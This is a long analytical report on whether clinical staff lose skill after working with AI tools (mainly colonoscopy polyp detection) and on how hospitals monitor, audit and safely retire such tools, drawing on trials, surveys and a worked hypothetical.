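To find out whether staff get worse at a task after doing it with AI, researchers have to switch the tool off and compare the staff's results with those from before it was introduced. Staff need the skill when the tool becomes unavailable, for example in a cyber-attack or when funding runs out, and they need it to check the output while the tool is running. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy.

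In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. Some of the growths (polyps) she finds are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and she can usually remove them during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly the endoscopist inspects the bowel.

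During colonoscopy, detection software marks suspected polyps on the live video. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without. Henry and East caution that the extra adenomas found with the software are mainly very small, so a higher rate achieved with AI may prevent fewer cancers than the same rate achieved by careful inspection.

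### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the software on or off by date, so endoscopists still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about the last three months before installation with those from about the first three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, when staff were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

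| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before installation | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after installation | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after installation | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be much smaller. If AI caused a fall of six points, about one patient in 17 went home with an adenoma that the endoscopist would have found with the skill they had a few months earlier.

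Even with the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A trial run only after the software arrived would have appeared to show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before each trial.

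Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. Among the five female endoscopists, the unaided rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 26.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. The two centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since people tend to drop back after an unusually good few months, with or without AI.

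### What else changed that winter

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested workload as another possible explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025). The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before installation to 1,382 afterwards, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas.

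But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. The endoscopists may have been no busier overall, but they were probably seeing a different mix of patients. Since the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, most of the later ones must have come after the suspension. The months before and after AI are therefore largely also the months before and after screening stopped.

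The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have reduced it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were under 60. However, this adjustment put patients of 61 and 85 in the same age group, and the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients were having the examination.

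Zhou also points out that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. If staff moved patients who seemed likely to have polyps to days when the software was on, the unaided rate would fall without any change in skill. The researchers also lacked withdrawal times, which would have shown whether endoscopists were spending less time on the inspection.

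The study's secondary results are weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than other critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published objections, notes that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, and finds this hard to reconcile with such a loss. But the average number of adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The change was not statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas did stay level, but there were too few to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

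Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to letters about the study, and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Detection that held up in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Their hospital installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Endoscopists worked with and without the software from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

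The researchers tracked detection over time with a running total of successes and failures, which can reveal a gradual change that an average would hide. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the software arrived improved in their unaided examinations. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant improvement or decline.

Henry and East also noticed that endoscopists had found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it, and had found more high-grade adenomas without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

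In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. (Thirty-one cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%, so the 1.8% figure must have a different denominator or be a mistake.) The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, a size at which software should make little difference. The team therefore thinks the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way that the matching missed.

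This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it weakens the study. If the matching failed to balance the number of patients with large cancers, it may also have failed to balance the number with adenomas. This problem affects the deskilling finding less, because that finding depends on the trend in unaided examinations rather than on the comparison between rooms. But endoscopists could have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

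### A Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that a national registry already recorded.

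The six experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced endoscopists found them in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, respectively. Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres | 4 | 1 | 3 |
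| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | No novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Period | 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| Unaided work after AI arrived | On days when the software was off | In rooms without the software | After removal of the software |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change in unaided detection | Fell by 6.0 points | Did not decline | No significant change |

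After the software was removed, the experienced Norwegian endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The difference was not significant, but the interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. The Norwegian figures would not show a decline that affected only adenomas smaller than 5 mm. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while they had it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little reason to change how they worked.

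Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that any deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. The Polish researchers measured unaided work while the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Fading would explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ, but not why the Japanese and Polish results do, because endoscopists in Japan also moved between working with and without AI. A dip of a few months might not show up in a three-year record, or experience might have made up for it. Or AI may have had no effect in Poland, and the change in patients may explain the fall.

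None of the three teams randomly assigned endoscopists to use AI or go without it. A trial could do this for several months, then switch the software off for everyone and compare the two groups over the same weeks, so that changes in season, waiting lists and workload would affect both. It would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more in practice because results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar.

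### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI did reduce detection in Poland, the endoscopists may have searched less carefully without losing any skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

The Polish figures support that doubt. After installation, endoscopists still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without AI, only 18% fewer unaided diagnostic examinations than in the earlier period, so they still had plenty of practice. This weakens the case for scheduled practice without AI as a remedy, because the trial had in effect already given them that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular AI use makes clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

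Troya and colleagues found in a separate eye-tracking experiment that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI help. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret this as a sign that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Such a habit could carry over to days when the software is off, but the experiment did not test that.

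van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put more attention into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. This need not harm patients as long as staff can still manage without the tool. They write that the Polish study shows this is already happening, but it measured only what endoscopists found, so it cannot show where their attention went instead.

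Experiments outside medicine show that unassisted performance can fall too quickly for forgetting to be a likely cause. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave some participants AI help with reading comprehension questions and then removed it. On the last three questions, those who had received help answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% of those who had worked alone. They also skipped more questions. Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation than adults forgetting how to read in one sitting. It is unclear whether doctors treating patients would respond the same way.

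If clinicians had only been making less effort, their detection could recover within days of switching the tool off, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. The Norwegian results fit a quick recovery but cannot show one. The researchers never measured unaided detection during the months of AI use, so there may have been no decline to recover from. A future study could record detection, withdrawal times and eye movements from the first day without AI. Recovery within the first few sessions would suggest that effort had dropped, whereas a gradual rise over several months would suggest that skill had been lost.

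### Trainees who start with AI

An experienced endoscopist who stops searching carefully can presumably start again, but a trainee may never have learned how. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes this "never-skilling" from "mis-skilling", in which people learn the tool's mistakes. For example, a trainee who repeatedly sees software mark harmless loops in blood vessels as aneurysms may start to think aneurysms look like that. The paper adds that experienced clinicians can be mis-skilled too.

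The effect on learning seems to depend on how much of the task the AI does. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), high-school students with unrestricted access to an AI system did better in mathematics practice. When they later worked alone, they did worse than students who had never had it. A tutor version that gave more structured support largely avoided this harm.

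Medical trainees have also learned from AI designed for teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes a randomised study of 12 radiology residents learning to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored an average of 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. The trainees still made every stitch themselves, and they kept their lead over a control group in three assessments without the guidance.

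Polyp-detection software does part of the searching, so it carries more risk of never-skilling, but there is little evidence on trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with those who had trained without it, and reported better quality measures in the AI-trained group's later colonoscopies. The study included only six endoscopists, so one unusually good or careless person could have caused the difference.

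In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate after its removal was almost the same as at the start. AI may have held back their learning, since they had gained many months of experience by then. They may also have had little left to learn, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group that trained without AI over the same period would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Some trainees also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

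*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) compared radiology residents' performance with and without AI but, despite its title, did not test for deskilling. Eight Italian residents scored lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with AI always on display. When AI was optional, they asked for its scores 70% of the time. AI help reduced their errors and made their scores more consistent with each other.

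When the AI's score was wrong by two to three points, a larger error than senior radiologists considered acceptable, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three points, their errors largely stopped growing and averaged just under three points. This is resistance to automation bias, and only to the larger errors, although Savardi and colleagues call it resilience to deskilling. To test for deskilling, they would have had to ask the residents to score more X-rays afterwards without the AI.

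The same confusion affects a scoping review of deskilling among physicians by Heudel (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*. Besides the Polish result, its evidence includes a 12% rise in false-positive recalls when radiologists saw wrong AI prompts, and pathologists who reversed more than 30% of their diagnoses under time pressure. Both figures describe how doctors respond to AI while using it, and doctors whose skills had not declined could make the same mistakes. Sánchez looked specifically for changes in performance without AI and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

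## What happens to tools after launch and when funding ends

The colonoscopy researchers could look for a loss of skill because there was a continuing record of how often endoscopists found polyps. Few AI tools have a comparable record. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. The services that run them therefore don't know how many patients the tool and the staff together miss.

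### A screening trial that counted its missed cancers

The MASAI trial in Sweden did count them. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial tool gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A single reading for every woman would have halved it, so most women in the AI group must have had only one reader.

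In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers to find out whether cancers were getting past that one reader. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women (roughly 82 women), and the standard group had 1.76 per 1,000 (roughly 93).

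AusDoc's headline overstates this result. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% lower rate with AI to an 18% higher one, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The trial therefore showed that halving the readings for most women did not lead to many more missed cancers, which a screening service needs to know before it drops its second reader.

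Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. But for those 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused illness, and the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

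Several features of the trial may have kept the radiologists effective. A low score reduced the number of readers from two to one, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Mammograms with the highest estimated risk still had two readers. Readers also looked at each image before they saw the tool's marks. The trial did not test these features separately, so we don't know which of them mattered. Radiologists might well look less carefully at a low-scoring mammogram because they expect it to be normal, but if this happened in Sweden, it did not make them miss enough cancers to show up in the totals.

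The researchers know how well the arrangement worked because they followed up the women. Such follow-up is rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US regulator had cleared by December 2025, and found only three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde searched one trial registry and one database of publications, so the search may have missed some trials, but probably not hundreds.

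Follow-up is also slow. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in early 2026. A cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the research. Buying the same tool does not give a hospital a control group or a research budget.

### Why nobody on the ward could judge the Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, from a US supplier of electronic patient records, is the best-known case of a tool that performed badly without its users realising. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. In a study published in 2021, researchers compared its alerts with the diagnoses in 38,455 hospital stays. They found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

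Abdelqader and colleagues also report that the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Together, these figures imply about 6,900 stays with an alert, about 830 of them involving sepsis. About 1,700 other patients had sepsis without an alert.

Sánchez points out that clinicians could not have worked this out from their own patients. Sepsis is uncommon, so even if a much better model had raised the same number of alerts and found 80% of the patients with sepsis, seven in ten of its alerts would still have been false. A nurse who answered ten alerts would find about three real cases with the better model and about one with the Epic model. But even with the better model, she would find one or none about a sixth of the time, so she could learn little from ten alerts about which kind of model she had.

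The missed cases were even harder to notice. When a patient developed sepsis without an alert, a doctor might recognise it from their blood pressure and temperature and start antibiotics. The record would then show a diagnosis and a treatment, and nobody on the ward would have a reason to ask whether the model should have produced an alert. Somebody had to list every patient with sepsis in the hospital and check which of them had triggered an alert to discover that the model was missing two-thirds of cases. Staff don't do that kind of check as part of bedside care.

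Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm flagging a patient for sepsis at two in the morning, the third sepsis alert of the shift, although the patient has no fever and seems well. With the Epic model, a clinician had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, so alert fatigue was predictable. The validation compared alerts with diagnoses. It did not measure how many alerts staff dismissed or whether any patient was harmed as a result. Because the model flagged only a third of sepsis cases, staff who ignored every alert would have lost its help with that third, while staff who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been wrong about the rest.

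Epic revised the model in 2022, so these figures describe an old version. Researchers now also have reporting standards for prediction models and for the early clinical evaluation of AI. Abdelqader and colleagues note that British and EU regulators have moved towards more structured oversight, but that monitoring after launch is rarely funded and even less often compulsory. In *Beyond the algorithm*, which includes the Epic model among its cases, Agyei (2026) argues that it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. A hospital could therefore install a better sepsis model and still have nobody assigned to count the patients it misses.

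### Plans that stop at the launch

In November, Yesil's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026) summarised a review of 12 studies of clinical AI projects. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

Yesil concludes that oversight disappears as soon as the software goes live, but the finding does not fully support this. Project teams often publish around the time of the launch, before there is any later oversight to describe, and a hospital can monitor a tool without writing about it. Yesil also does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the 12 studies were chosen. Still, a team that had set up permanent oversight would probably have mentioned it, so the fact that none did is some evidence for Yesil's conclusion.

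*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two NHS deployments, and its results suggest that the gap exists before launch. The projects had completed more of the items on data protection and purchasing than on staff readiness, testing with local patients, and monitoring. The least complete areas included stop rules, the conditions agreed in advance for switching a tool off. The study covered only two deployments, and the researchers did not check whether different assessors would give the same scores. The pattern still makes sense, because a hospital cannot lawfully share patient data or sign a contract without the paperwork, but it can launch a tool without deciding when to stop using it.

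Many hospitals rely on complaints and reports of serious harm to detect problems. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), these signals are unlikely to be enough for generative AI. They seem even less suited to a tool that marks scans as normal. A patient who learns of a cancer a year after a "normal" result may not know that software read the scan, and so has no reason to complain about the software.

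The same paper proposes that developers track changes in a product's accuracy and stability, while the organisations that use it check whether it fits safely into their work. According to the paper, data held in separate systems may make this difficult. For example, a developer may have every output from 50 hospitals but none of the later diagnoses, while each hospital has its own diagnoses but can't tell whether the product's misses there are unusual.

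*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations between patients and an AI system, says that asking clinicians to look at a few cases when they have time is likely to miss important kinds of failure. Reviewing every message would be impractical, and tired reviewers would make mistakes. The paper recommends asking a supplier how often people review conversations, how they select them, and what has changed as a result. If reviewers' findings never lead to a new threshold or a different response, the service is paying for review that doesn't make the tool safer.

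This work takes analysts and specialist time, which some hospitals have much more of than others. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review with an emphasis on the United States, found that the ability to oversee AI is concentrated in a small number of well-resourced institutions.

### England's AI Diagnostic Fund

The AI Diagnostic Fund is a well-documented example of a central fund paying NHS hospitals to adopt AI. NHS England announced the £21 million fund in 2023 to pay for AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. It hoped the tools would speed up lung cancer diagnosis and reduce backlogs.

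NHS England expected the tools to be in clinical use from December 2023. The first trusts began using them in spring 2024. Of the 66 trusts, 24 had started by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, trace some of the delay to contracts. Regional imaging networks chose the tools but had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts. Suppliers that lost the competition asked for explanations, and some brought legal challenges. The timetable also put much of the early work in winter, when hospital staff have the least spare time.

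In *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026), Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues report that clinical staff often coordinated the project on top of their normal jobs. They found that a dedicated project manager made a great difference, but some trusts did not have one, so staff there had to learn how to coordinate the project as they went along. Some members of the panels that chose the tools also lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and their ability to tell bids apart.

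The trusts planned to keep people reading the images. Staff training presented the tools as decision support, to be looked at only after the person reporting the scan had formed their own view. This is similar to what MASAI's readers did, and it should protect patients if staff keep to it when they are busy.

Checking whether staff keep to it, and whether patients benefit, requires data that many trusts struggled to provide. NHS England required figures from before the launch and from three, six and 12 months after it. When Ramsay and colleagues checked, eight of 11 networks had submitted the first set, and some entries were incomplete, particularly those on cancer outcomes. Staff had to extract numbers from several systems at short notice with little guidance.

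Ramsay and colleagues suggest following up cases where the human reader and the AI disagreed, since these show most directly who was right. But they warn that such disagreements are hard to capture in a live service. To find out whether the tools lead to earlier cancer diagnoses, a trust would have to link its radiology records to the cancer registry. Some areas had no linked data, and trusts also needed analysts to work with such data.

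Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. Some networks reorganised their reporting services or introduced new software at about the same time as the AI, and a national lung cancer screening programme was expanding. A few of these changes had already reduced backlogs before the AI started. In the first months, trusts may also adjust the threshold at which a tool flags a scan, to control demand for follow-up CT scans. A fall in flagged scans could then be due to a change in the tool, the patients or the settings.

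The evaluators reviewed 114 studies of AI in radiology from around the world and found none that examined whether services could sustain the tools in the long run. They list sustainability as a gap for their next phase of research. They found no harm to patients from the fund's tools, but delays prevented them from studying the tools in routine use, so they could not have ruled harm out.

Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the British government announced a further £20 million to take AI chest X-ray tools to every trust in England by 2029. By then, half of England's trusts had the technology, and staff had used it in assessing more than four million patients. According to early data, radiologists take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". These figures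 may not compare like with like, and other changes in the service could account for part of any improvement.

Digital Health's report gives no separate figure for monitoring the tools or for keeping them running in trusts that already have them. A new grant postpones the funding problem but does not settle who will pay once the grant is spent. Trusts that pay from their own budgets will have to weigh the cost every year against spending on nurses and scanners, and the audit is the part that nobody on the ward would miss if it were cut.

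### A hypothetical tool that loses its grant

This case is invented and does not describe any trust in the fund. A hospital uses a two-year grant to buy a tool that clears scans and to employ an auditor who checks the tool's work. For the first few months, radiologists reread every scan that the tool clears. They find almost no errors, and the hospital needs them elsewhere, so they stop. The auditor keeps rereading a random 5% of cleared scans.

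As in the earlier screening example, the tool flags 1,080 of 10,000 patients, 90 of them correctly, and clears the other 8,920, ten of whom have the disease. By the missed-case formula, all ten now go undiagnosed, because nobody is left to catch the tool's misses.

The 1,080 patients the tool flagged come back for further tests, which show who had the disease, so the auditor can report how many of the flags were right. The 8,920 patients it cleared have no further test, so the auditor has no result to compare with the tool's. When one of the ten patients whose disease the tool missed falls ill a year later, her doctors need to know what is wrong now, and none of them has to find out who or what read the old scan.

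The auditor's sample is meant to cover this gap, but it is much too small. Five per cent of 8,920 is 446 scans. Each of the ten missed patients has a one in 20 chance of being included, so the sample will contain half a missed case on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. If the tool missed 20 patients, that chance would still be 36%.

An audit that finds no missed cases is therefore weak evidence that the tool is safe. Finding none in 446 scans is statistically compatible with nearly 60 missed cases among all 8,920. A tool that missed 60 patients and found 90 would have a sensitivity of 60%, worse than the 80% that staff in the example achieve unaided. The auditor would have to reread about 26% of the cleared scans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed patients.

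Linking the list of cleared patients to later diagnoses is far more efficient, because the auditor then needs to read only the few scans of patients who were later diagnosed. Suppose doctors diagnose eight of the ten missed patients within two years. A search of hospital records and the disease registry would find all eight, along with other patients whose disease was invisible or absent at the time of the scan.

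In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. They saw signs of cancer on 37 of them (31%) and nothing abnormal on the other 82. At that rate, the eight patients would turn up among about 26 diagnoses. The table assumes that the auditor takes two minutes over a scan and recognises every missed case.

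| Method | Scans to reread | Reading time | Missed patients found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of cleared scans | 446 | 15 hours | 0.5 |
| Random 26% of cleared scans | 2,319 | 77 hours | 2.6 |
| All cleared scans | 8,920 | 297 hours | 10 |
| Scans of patients diagnosed within two years | 26 | 1 hour | 8 |

An analyst needs time and permission to link the records, and linkage misses patients who move abroad or die of something else first. An auditor who knows that every patient on the list later became ill may see faint signs that no reasonable reader would have acted on, so it helps to mix in scans from patients who stayed well. Linkage also comes too late for the eight patients, who have already been diagnosed. But if most of their tumours were in the same part of the image, such as behind the heart, the hospital could recheck that area on other patients' scans and might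 find the remaining two before they became ill.

A random sample is still useful for finding faults that affect many patients. If an update made the tool clear half of all diseased patients, linkage might take a year to reveal the fault, while a sample could reveal it within weeks. The auditor could also improve the chance of finding missed cases by rereading the cleared scans with the highest risk scores, which are likely to include borderline cases, but this would not find a tumour in a scan that the tool had given a very low risk score.

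Then the grant ends. The hospital does not renew the tool's licence, and the auditor's contract ends the same day. The supplier closes the hospital's account, which held the risk scores and the record of which scans the tool had cleared. The images are still in the hospital's archive, but each report says "no abnormality", whether a radiologist or the tool wrote it. Most of the late diagnoses have yet to happen, and when they do, nobody will have a list of the scans the tool cleared to check them against.

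Switching the tool off also means radiologists have to go back to reading the 8,920 scans it had taken off their hands, which is about 300 hours of work for every 10,000 patients. Even if they have lost none of their unassisted skill, the number of missed patients rises from 10 to 20, as in the earlier table.

### What a safe shutdown needs

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that governance start before a hospital buys a tool and continue until the hospital retires it, with accountable owners and an advance plan for returning to the old way of working. For the hypothetical hospital, a safe shutdown would include the following steps.

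- Name a senior member of staff, on a permanent contract, who is responsible for the tool's past results after the grant ends.
- Before the supplier closes the account, export a record for every patient: the date, the version of the tool, the threshold in force, the score, the result, and whether a person also read the scan.
- Test how well staff read scans without the tool while it is still running, and arrange practice for those who need it.
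- Find the reading hours first and set the switch-off date afterwards. If the hours are not available, extend the licence until they are.
- Reread the cleared scans with the highest risk scores, and any group of scans in which the audit has already found mistakes.
- Link the cleared patients to later diagnoses one and two years after the last scan, and set aside money for this in the original grant application.
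- Agree how to tell patients whose disease the tool missed, and report serious cases to the manufacturer and the regulator.
- Tell GPs and other referring doctors which scans only the tool had read, so that they do not rely too heavily on an old "normal" result when a patient has new symptoms.

A hospital with little money should do the export first. It may take an analyst only a few days, and without it nobody can do the linkage later, even if new funding arrives.

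## Surveys and interviews on what staff understand and trust

Hospital records can show that a nurse ignored a correct alert, but not why she did so or whether anybody had taught her what the tool does. To find out, researchers have to ask staff or watch them at work.

### Training and knowledge

Twenter (2026) reported in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* that the share of nurses using AI every day had doubled to 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work.

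In *Artificial Intelligence and the Health Workforce*, Miller and Mutha (2025) searched for literature relevant to the United States and found little research on how AI affects health workers. Only two of the 12 items they chose were research studies. One was a review of earlier literature, and the other was an interview study of 72 professionals, who disagreed about whether AI would improve clinical skills or erode them. Miller and Mutha noted that studies of roles and skills were largely about physicians.

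Three studies from 2026 asked about training, but none tested what staff had learned. Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence and the Association Between Clinical Decision‐Making*, surveyed 210 intensive-care nurses in Egypt, 81% of whom had received some support or training in using AI tools. That could mean anything from a week's course to a brief demonstration by a colleague. In Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, people working in cancer care described training sessions of an hour or two, which some staff had no time to attend. In the third study, a survey of 65 radiologists, 13 wanted more training or feedback. The others may have understood the tool well, or they may have disliked it and not wanted to learn more.

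A hospital would learn more from a short test. The hospital could ask staff how many patients a tool with 95% sensitivity will miss among 100 who have the condition, or which patients were missing from the tool's training data.

The Egyptian interviews suggest that some nurses are unsure which of their tools use AI. Asked about AI, some described barcode checks on medicines and the safety limits on drug pumps, and one praised an "intelligent" pump for catching a wrong dose. Alanazi and colleagues did not count such devices as AI unless they made predictions or adapted to new data. A pump with a fixed limit stops every dose above that limit, whereas a program that predicts sepsis may work well for most patients but badly for those on dialysis. A nurse who thinks of both as the same kind of machine may trust the prediction as much as the pump.

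### Radiologists who trust a tool when it agrees with them

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US practice. Any radiologist in the practice with access to a commercial tool that marks suspected bleeding inside the skull on CT scans could answer, and 65 did so anonymously, including 23 specialists in brain imaging. Participation was voluntary, so radiologists with complaints may have been keener to respond.

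| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 12 (18%) |
| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 22 (34%) |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with my interpretation | 33 (51%) |
| I trust the tool when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3%) |
| The tool makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35%) |
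| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the tool | 21 (32%) |
| I look less thoroughly than usual if the tool labels a scan negative | 4 (6%) |

In the second row, the other 43 did not necessarily think the tool was worth the time, because "neutral" answers counted as not agreeing. Only 19 would recommend keeping it.

A radiologist who trusts an AI tool only when it agrees with her gets no protection against missed diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed. She and the tool both find the bleed in 75 patients, she alone finds it in five, the tool alone finds it in 15, and both miss it in the other five. If she dismisses the tool whenever they disagree, she diagnoses the same 80 patients as she would without it. The tool could have helped only the 15 patients whose bleeds she missed and it found, and she rejects its advice on all of them. The five whose bleeds both miss may be slightly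 worse off than without the tool, because a second "normal" makes her surer of her mistake and less likely to ask a colleague.

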